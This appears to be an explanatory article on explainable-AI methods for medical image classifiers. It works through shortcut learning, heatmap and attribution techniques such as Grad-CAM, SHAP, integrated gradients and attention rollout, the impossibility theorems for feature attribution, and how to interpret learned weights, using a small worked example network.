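# Explaining deep networks with causal diagrams and visual weights, and their use in medical diagnosis

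## What a deep network computes and what explaining it means

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many successive layers of simple arithmetic. In medical imaging the input is usually a scan, stored as a grid of brightness values, and the output is a score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia or a malignant tumour. Developers collect scans with known diagnoses, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores match those diagnoses well, so no programmer writes the rule that connects scan to score. Anyone with the file can inspect every step of the arithmetic, but a radiologist cannot tell from a list of millions of multiplications why one patient's scan got a high score.

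Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain how a network reaches its score. Some of its methods produce images, most often a heatmap, which uses colours laid over the scan to mark the parts that contributed to the score. Others produce diagrams, in which boxes represent parts of the computation and arrows show the effect of one part on another.

### Units, layers and a network small enough to check

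A network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a thesis on medical image classification, Carloni (2025) writes a whole layer as y = φ(Wx + b), where x holds the inputs, W the weights, b the biases, and y the activations, and φ is the fixed function.

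A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a chain of linear steps is itself one linear step.

Consider an example network with two inputs. L is 1 if the scan shows a lesion and 0 if it does not. M is 1 if the scan carries a hospital's marker, such as a metal tag in the corner of the image, and 0 otherwise. Two units feed one output:

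h1 = ReLU(L + M)

h2 = ReLU(L + M − 1)

y = h1 − h2

An output of 1 means "disease" and 0 means "no disease". There are only four possible inputs, so a small table can list the network's output for each one.

| Lesion (L) | Marker (M) | h1 | h2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the sum inside h2 is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. In the last row, h1 is 2, and subtracting h2 brings the output down to 1. The output is therefore 1 whenever the lesion or the marker is present, so the network diagnoses disease in a healthy patient whose scan carries the marker.

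### Training and the gradient

The weights in the example network were simple enough to pick by hand. Training sets the weights in a real network by searching for values that make a loss function small. The loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers.

The search relies on the gradient, the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is 2, and lowering the weight slightly should reduce the loss. The training procedure moves every weight a small step against its gradient and repeats this, often many thousands of times. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients efficiently by working from the output back towards the input and reusing each layer's result for the layer before it.

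After training, the weights stay fixed, and the method used to adjust them can instead measure how fast the disease score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Many heatmaps start from this rate. It describes the effect of a small change to the current scan, which can be quite different from the effect of removing the pixel's contents.

### Filters, feature maps and patches

A small scan of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, so a unit connected to every pixel would need 50,176 weights. Convolutional networks avoid this by using filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If its left column holds −1s, its middle column 0s and its right column 1s, the sum is 0 over an evenly grey area and large where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right. The sums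 form a grid called a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the filter uses the same nine weights at every position, it can detect the pattern anywhere in the image. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and Carloni describes how networks trained to recognise objects often progress in this way from detecting edges to textures to parts of objects.

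The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels on each side gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The patches then exchange information through attention. For each patch, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To measure how well one patch matches another, it multiplies the query of the first by the key of the second, number by number, and adds up the products. It then rescales these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 for any one patch. The patch's new content is the sum of all the patches' values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

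The smallest model in that paper does this twelve times in each of its twelve layers, so every image produces 144 tables of attention weights. This model has 86 million learned numbers, and the largest has 632 million. Nobody can read a diagnosis from that many numbers as one can from h1 and h2.

### Three things that go by the name of weight

A learned weight is a number that training sets, and it is the same for every patient. An attention weight varies from scan to scan because the network computes it from each scan's own queries and keys. An attribution is a score that an explanation method assigns, usually afterwards, to a part of the input or an internal unit for how much it contributed to the output. People also call attributions "importance weights", but the network does not use them in its computation, and two methods can give different attributions for the same network and scan.

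The example network shows how far apart these can be. Its learned weights treat L and M identically: both enter h1 and h2 with a weight of 1. For a scan with a marker and no lesion, though, a sensible attribution gives the marker all the credit and the lesion none. (If both are present the right division is much less obvious, since the output would still be 1 without either one of them.)

Attention weights cause the most confusion, because they are easy to draw over the image and look like a heatmap of importance. Take three patches with attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that their values are the single numbers 0, 5 and 1. Each patch contributes its weight times its value, so the contributions are 0, 1 and 0.1, and the patch with the largest weight adds nothing. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) caution in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast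 MRI, that raw attention gives only a partial view of how information flows through a transformer and may not match the importance of a feature.

### Shortcuts

The marker in the example network is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease. A network could learn this shortcut if, at the hospital that supplied the training scans, every sick patient had both a lesion and a marker and every healthy patient had neither. The rules "lesion", "marker", "lesion or marker" and "lesion and marker" would then all give the right answer on every scan, so testing on more scans from the same hospital could not distinguish them. At a second hospital, where technicians give every patient a marker, the example network would output 1 for everyone.

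Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it.

The metal tag is a real example. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined,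 but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A good part of the 0.931 therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart. A trivial rule based only on the hospital scored 0.861. On images from a third source, in Indiana, the network's score fell to 0.815.

In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all cases came from Mount Sinai, AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The direction of the change is clear, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

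The tag's role is less certain than later accounts suggest. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify hospitals, for instance by the tag. In the original study, however, the heatmaps that highlighted the tag came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to predict the hospital. That network did not need the tag, because most regions of an NIH image were enough alone to identify the source. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers may be able to recover information about a hospital from a network's activations even if the network does not rely on it for the diagnosis. To show that a network relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue, or break its link with the disease, and see whether the predictions change.

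Treatment can create shortcuts too. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is a good clue that a doctor has already diagnosed one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The paper's own test of a newer model, MedCLIP, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, though some of the drain labels in that test were wrong. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other documented cues, including the make of an MRI scanner and surgical ink on skin.

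### What counts as an explanation

An explanation can concern one prediction or a whole model. For a patient with a marker and no lesion, "the marker produced the 1" is a local explanation, because it accounts only for that patient's output. "The output is 1 if there is a lesion or a marker" is a global explanation, and for the example network it is complete. Local explanations can each be correct and still mislead the reader. Someone who looked only at patients with a lesion and no marker would see every output attributed to the lesion and would never learn about the marker. A real network has too many possible scans to tabulate, so a global explanation of it has to be a summary that omits some of its behavior.

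Developers can train a network without regard to explaining it and then try to explain it afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation, or they can build a model that people can read from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends the second approach wherever errors have serious consequences, arguing that explaining opaque models helps perpetuate bad practice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. They point out that some researchers had described attention this way before later work cast doubt on the claim.

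The two common standards for checking an explanation are plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how right an explanation looks to a person, regardless of what the network computed. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a pneumonia heatmap, which is plausible if it highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computed. The same heatmap would be unfaithful if the network's score came from a tag in the corner of the image.

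Anyone who wants to use these pictures and diagrams in medicine needs to know whether they accurately describe the network and whether they help people reach better diagnoses. They can do either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights, because sensible-looking ones would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. Conversely, Poolpol and colleagues note that a heatmap may be faithful but clinically uninformative if the model relies on something other than the disease. A faithful heatmap of the metal tag would help an engineer repair the network, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about the patient's lungs.

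## How heatmaps assign importance to parts of an image

A program draws a heatmap from a number for each part of the scan, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate these numbers. The choice of method matters, for instance, when a patient has both a lesion and a marker (L = M = 1), because either one alone is enough for the example network to output 1. Several methods change the inputs gradually, so from here on L and M can also take values between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel.

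### The plain gradient

The simplest heatmap colours each pixel by its gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified this by comparison with a linear model. If the score for a class were S(I) = w·I + b, with one weight in w for each pixel of the image I, then the size of a weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it well, and the weights of that function are the gradients:

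w = ∂S/∂I, calculated at I₀

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result. The calculation takes a single pass of backpropagation.

The map shows where a slight change to the image would change the score fastest. At L = M = 1, raising L slightly raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, so y = h1 − h2 stays the same. The same is true of M. Both gradients are therefore 0, and the heatmap is blank even though the network has classified the patient as diseased.

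Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this as a basic defect. They argue that if two inputs differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature should get some credit. They illustrate the problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is higher than at x = 0. The example network computes the same function, with L + M in place of x.

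### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct way to measure a region's importance is to cover it and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the output at every position. A region's importance is the score for the full image minus the score with that region covered. In one of their photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's most probable label changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face.

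When L = M = 1, covering only the lesion or only the marker leaves the output at 1, because the other is still visible. The output drops to 0 only when both are covered. If the square is too small to cover both at once, occlusion gives a blank map here too. The same could happen with a scan showing two separate tumours if either were enough for the diagnosis.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid many random parts of the image at once. Their program starts with a grid of seven by seven cells and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Then it multiplies the image by this mask, so that the image goes dark wherever the mask is off, and records the network's score. After thousands of masks (4,000 for one network in the paper and 8,000 for another), the importance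 of a pixel p is the average score over the masks that left p visible:

S(p) = E[ f(image × mask) | mask(p) = 1 ]

RISE needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so an outsider can use it on a product whose internals are secret. However, each mask requires a full run of the network, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that some maps were noisy, because even thousands of masks are a small sample of the possible masks.

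For the patient with a lesion and a marker, the output is 1 whenever at least one of them is visible, so L and M both get a score of 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these scores as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. A useless pixel therefore still gets a nonzero score, and only the differences between scores within a RISE map are informative. If the patient has only the marker, M gets 1 and the empty spot where a lesion might have been gets 0.5, because the marker is visible in half of the masks that leave that spot uncovered.

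### Dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine adding features to an empty image one at a time and crediting each with the change in output when it arrives. If the lesion comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the marker then adds nothing. If the marker comes first, it takes all the credit. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, here 0.5 for each. With n features, the formula for feature i is

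φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the network's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as a common standard for several earlier methods. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three of the following properties. First, the attributions and a constant for the empty input add up to the output. Second, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution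 does not fall.

The theorem doesn't define "missing", and a network for chest X-rays has no input value that marks a patch of lung as missing. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, v(S) is the average output over the values that the missing features could take, given the ones that are present. This is hard to calculate, so programs often treat the features as independent or fill the gaps with average values. An image of 196 patches also has about 10⁵⁹ sets of patches, too many to evaluate, so programs try a sample of sets or group the pixels into larger blocks. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's shortcuts, fits a linear model to the outputs for a sample of sets, weighting the sets so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

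Integrated gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for the flat gradient. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the actual scan x. The program computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

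Both inputs equal α at every step on the way from L = M = 0 to L = M = 1. While α is below 0.5, L + M is below 1, so h2 is off and the gradient is 1. Above 0.5, the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so L and M each get 0.5.

The attributions sum to 1, the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness, which can be used to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference, and they recommend adding steps if the sum is off.

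Shapley values and integrated gradients happen to agree on this patient. Sundararajan and colleagues show that they differ for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either number alone leaves the minimum at 0. The paper calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Its proof that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a list of reasonable axioms does not settle the choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that each such proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance.

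| Method | Question | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast would the output change if this input changed slightly? | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | How far does the output fall without this input? | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | What is the average output when this input is visible and the other is visible half the time? | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | How much does this input add, averaged over every order of arrival? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
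| Integrated gradients from zero | How much of the output's rise comes from this input as both brighten together? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row is a correct answer to one question but can mislead a reader who has a different one in mind. A developer who wants to know whether the network has learned to use the marker could wrongly conclude from the zeros that it hasn't. A doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis would stay the same without the marker could take the 0.5 to mean that the diagnosis is half in doubt, even though removing the marker changes nothing.

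### Grad-CAM

The example network has no image positions, so Grad-CAM, perhaps the most familiar kind of heatmap in medical imaging, does not apply to it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, where they expected the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. For a class c with score yᶜ, the steps are:

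1. Compute the gradient of yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ.
2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace negative results with zero: ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of four cells each, (4, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0, 2), with weights of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is (2, −3, 0, −1), and ReLU turns this into (2, 0, 0, 0), so the heatmap highlights only the first quarter of the image. The last cell contains both patterns, but the evidence against the class is stronger there. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only evidence for the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

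Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each of their last feature maps and compute the class scores directly from those averages. In such a network, the CAM heatmap breaks the class score down exactly, because the average of its cells equals the score without the bias. Other networks have further nonlinear layers between the feature maps and the scores, so the weights αₖ are an approximation.

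Averaging the gradients can also lose information. If a feature map is active in two places, and the gradient is 1 at one, −1 at the other and 0 everywhere else, the map's weight is 0 and it adds nothing to the heatmap. HiResCAM, a later variant that Poolpol and colleagues included in their breast MRI study, avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

### Attention and attention rollout

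A vision transformer already computes attention weights, so the quickest way to make a heatmap is to plot some of them. The usual choice is the last layer's weights for the classification token, an extra slot alongside the image patches that collects information for the final decision. These weights show which slots the token drew on in that layer. By then, however, each patch's slot also holds information from other parts of the image, so its position does not reliably show where the information came from.

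Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the mixture back to the input with a method they called attention rollout. Each layer has several tables of attention weights, and they average these into one table W. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so a patch keeps some of its old content, and they account for this by mixing W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for every patch keeping its own content:

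A = 0.5W + 0.5I

They then multiply all the layers' tables together. Suppose the classification token gives patch 1 an attention weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and patch 1 gives patch 2 a weight of 0.5 in the first. Halving makes these 0.3 and 0.25, so the route from patch 2 through patch 1 to the token has a weight of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The multiplication adds up the weights of all such routes.

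Abnar and Zuidema tested this on language. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of film reviews, they measured each word's importance with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The large improvement may therefore be specific to the first model or to the first way of measuring importance.

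Rollout uses only the attention weights. Like a map of raw attention, it ignores the values that the weights multiply, and it also ignores the other processing between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a mathematical study of the method, therefore uses "influence" to mean only the flow that rollout calculates, not what happens to the network's activations.

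### Choices that change the picture

Two people can apply the same method to the same network and scan and get different heatmaps, for example because they chose different baselines. If integrated gradients starts from a scan that already has a marker (L = 0, M = 1), the output is 1 at both ends of the path, and L and M both get 0 instead of the earlier 0.5. Their Shapley values are also 0 at a hospital that marks every scan, if the program fills in missing features from that hospital's scans.

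A black baseline causes a different problem. A pixel that is black in the scan does not change along the path, so integrated gradients gives it exactly 0, however much the network relies on that pixel being dark. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect in methods that multiply gradients by pixel values, which could never highlight a black ball on a white background. This matters on X-rays, where air is dark and a collapsed lung shows up partly as air in the wrong place.

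The main choice in using Grad-CAM is which layer to compute the map from. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer gave a map of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 block of pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Enlarging the map blends neighbouring cells, which gives the coloured blob its smooth outline. This outline cannot trace the edge of a lesion smaller than a cell. Earlier layers may have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from these layers were much worse at separating one class from another.

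Maps of plain gradients tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues showed that a pixel's gradient can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range looked best to them, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, so the results are evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some of the noisy copies contain brightness values outside the valid range, which adds new noise to the map, as much as 12.6% of it by the paper's estimate. Smoothing also doesn't help with the example network, because a little noise around L = M = 1 leaves L + M above 1, where the gradient is still 0.

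The last step is to turn the numbers into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels with extreme gradients can leave the rest of a map almost black, so they recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. They also found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, but taking absolute values hides whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Sundararajan and colleagues drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red on a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina. The lesions had green edges and red interiors, which would have looked alike if the map had used absolute values.

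Many programs rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, as *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) does with attention rollout. A map in which all patches matter almost equally can then look as vivid as one with a single decisive patch, and the colours on two patients' scans are not comparable.

### Maps for one diagnosis and maps for all of them

Most of these methods start from the score for one class, so a user can request separate maps for "malignant" and "benign" from the same scan. Petsiuk and colleagues used a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The RISE map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black one. Raw attention and attention rollout are class-agnostic, so they produce one map whatever the diagnosis. If a breast scan contains a cyst and a tumour, rollout may highlight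 both without showing which one supports "malignant".

Maps computed from different class scores can still look alike. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU, produces sharp, detailed maps. But when Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost the same.

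The score used to make a heatmap can be either a raw class score or a probability. Networks usually convert their raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "malignant" can rise just because the score for "benign" fell. Grad-CAM uses the raw score, while RISE usually uses the probability. A RISE map for one diagnosis can therefore also highlight evidence against the others.

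Researchers can convert between class-specific maps and maps that don't depend on the class. Gradient attention rollout makes rollout class-specific by including the gradients of a chosen class in the calculation. Poolpol and colleagues did the reverse, averaging class-specific maps over all the diagnoses, using absolute gradients, to compare them fairly with attention. The differences between methods then became much smaller in tests that removed patches from the scan, so part of the advantage of methods like Grad-CAM may come from targeting a specific diagnosis.

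### Which methods are still in use

Most of these techniques are old by the standards of the field. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024), which covers medical imaging, places the most active period of invention between 2017 and 2020. The plain gradient and occlusion are older, but the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the plain gradient, followed by Grad-CAM as the coarser and less noisy alternative.

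In 2026, Poolpol and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, attention rollout and five other methods based on gradients, attention or both. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also uses Grad-CAM and rollout, with RISE as a control. RISE treats every network as a black box, which helps separate differences between networks from differences between explanation methods. It also appears in *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of methods for networks that locate objects. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) applies Shapley values to video.

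### The impossibility theorems

A second network outputs h2 alone, ReLU(L + M − 1), which gives 1 only if the lesion and the marker are both present. At L = M = 1, Shapley values and integrated gradients from zero again give 0.5 and 0.5. But removing the marker changes this network's output from 1 to 0, while it didn't change the original network's output. Nobody could tell from the attributions alone which network produced them.

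*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this problem applies to every method that is both complete and linear. As before, a method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if there are several baseline images). A method is linear if, when a network adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

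The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of interest. The second is that the family of possible networks can combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

A network whose output depends on only one pixel shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 in the scan and 0 in the baseline. By completeness, its attribution equals the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Whether the output is flat, rising or falling between 0.7 and 0.9, the output at 0 can take any value, so the attribution can be any number. The argument extends to scans with many pixels because linearity ensures that pixels the network ignores do not affect this pixel's attribution.

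If someone uses the attribution alone to decide whether a network is sensitive to small changes in the marker, there is a limit to how accurate they can be. The accuracy they can guarantee on sensitive networks plus the accuracy they can guarantee on insensitive ones is at most 1, which flipping a coin also achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. A positive attribution therefore does not prove that more of a feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not prove that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this last inference, treating Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result.

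The theorem concerns guarantees over all the networks in a family, and the methods might work better on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images such as handwritten digits. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near chance on the images. The image experiments tested the importance of single pixels, while a radiologist is more likely to ask about a whole region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how the methods would do on regions of a real scan.

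Most attribution methods still describe a linear network correctly. The plain gradient also reliably shows whether a network is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, which SHAP and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to do. The theorem does not apply to occlusion, RISE, Grad-CAM or attention because they are not complete, but this does not show that they are reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question exactly and then running the network many times on altered images. For example, a program can test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output by setting those pixels to random values and checking whether the score changes. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows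 exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method works for a small suspect region already identified, but not for searching a whole scan.

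## What the learned weights show when they are drawn

Unlike a heatmap, a picture of the learned weights is the same for every patient and needs no baseline, but it is hard to interpret.

### Filters as small pictures

A program can draw a first-layer filter as a small image, with high weights bright and low ones dark. The edge filter described earlier, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, becomes black, grey and white stripes. The image looks like the edge the filter detects because, among patches of equal contrast, the weighted sum is largest for the patch that most resembles the filter.

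Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) noted in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers often publish pictures of first-layer weights but rarely of deeper ones. A deeper filter takes feature maps as input instead of pixel brightness. If it covers five by five positions in 200 feature maps, it has 200 grids of 25 weights, and a bright square in the 83rd grid means only that the filter responds more strongly to whatever map 83 detects at that position.

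Voss and colleagues interpreted the grids using feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. They worked on InceptionV1, an older network that classifies everyday photographs. For a unit that responds to cars, they made one such image for each position in its grid of weights. Windows appeared in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones, so the weights show roughly how the unit recognises a car. The method can fail if a position responds to several very different things, because it produces only one image per position.

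Most units also have too many inputs to draw. Voss and colleagues usually drew only the largest weights, and they say they do not know how much the many small ones contribute to the computation. They also tried approximating all the grids as mixtures of a few component grids. This worked well for a group of units that detect fine texture beside coarse texture, whose weights were largely mixtures of one "fine" and one "coarse" component. For other units, the components were as hard to interpret as the original weights.

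### Multiplying weights across layers

A program can draw the connection between units two layers apart by multiplying the weights along each route between them and adding up the products, ignoring the ReLUs. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. One unit in InceptionV1 combined several detectors that distinguish colour from black and white, and its expanded weights showed that together they detected an absence of colour in the centre.

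Ignoring the ReLUs can also make a real connection disappear. In the example network, L reaches the output through h1 with a weight of 1 × 1 = 1, and through h2 with a weight of 1 × (−1) = −1. These add up to an expanded weight of 0, and the expanded weight for M is also 0. The picture would be blank, although a lesion alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

The same thing happens in InceptionV1. Some of its units detect boundaries by responding to a change between coarse and fine texture, in either direction. An earlier unit that detects fine texture excites them by one route and inhibits them by another, and the two effects cancel in the expanded weights. Voss and colleagues suggest looking instead for the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units. This gradient is 1 between L and the output of the example network, which would reveal the connection.

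### Does a large weight mark a sign of disease?

A linear model has no ReLUs to ignore, and its weights are the whole rule. If a large weight marks a sign of disease anywhere, it should do so here. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that it need not. Suppose that one sensor on a patient's head picks up a disease signal mixed with noise, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the noise:

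x1 = disease + noise

x2 = noise

The perfect rule is x1 − x2, the first sensor's reading minus the second's, with weights of 1 and −1. If the noise is 3, a sick patient has readings of 4 and 3, and a healthy patient has readings of 3 and 3. The second reading is the same for both, so on its own it carries no information about the disease. A map of the weights would still colour both sensors equally strongly, and a reader could take the −1 to mean that activity at the second sensor is evidence against the disease. Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another variable.

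A suppressor can have the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues constructed two groups of patients who differed on average only in x1, with noise correlated between the channels. The best linear rule gave x2 twice the weight of x1. The correlation with the diagnosis was 0.83 for x1, 0.04 for x2, and 0.92 for the rule. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

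The weights describe the rule correctly, since it needs x2 to remove the noise, but they don't show where the disease is. These examples prove that the mistake is possible, but they don't show how common it is in real recordings.

### Converting weights into activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy reverses the question. The weights w describe how to extract a signal ŝ from the data, while an activation pattern a describes how strongly that signal appears in each channel. ("Activation" refers here to the brain and not to units in a network.) For a single signal, the formula is

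a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the channels. Suppose the disease signal has variance 1 and the noise, independent of it, has variance 4. Then x1 has variance 5, x2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. The entry for x1 is 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1, and the entry for x2 is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. Since ŝ has variance 1, the pattern is (1, 0), and the suppressor has disappeared.

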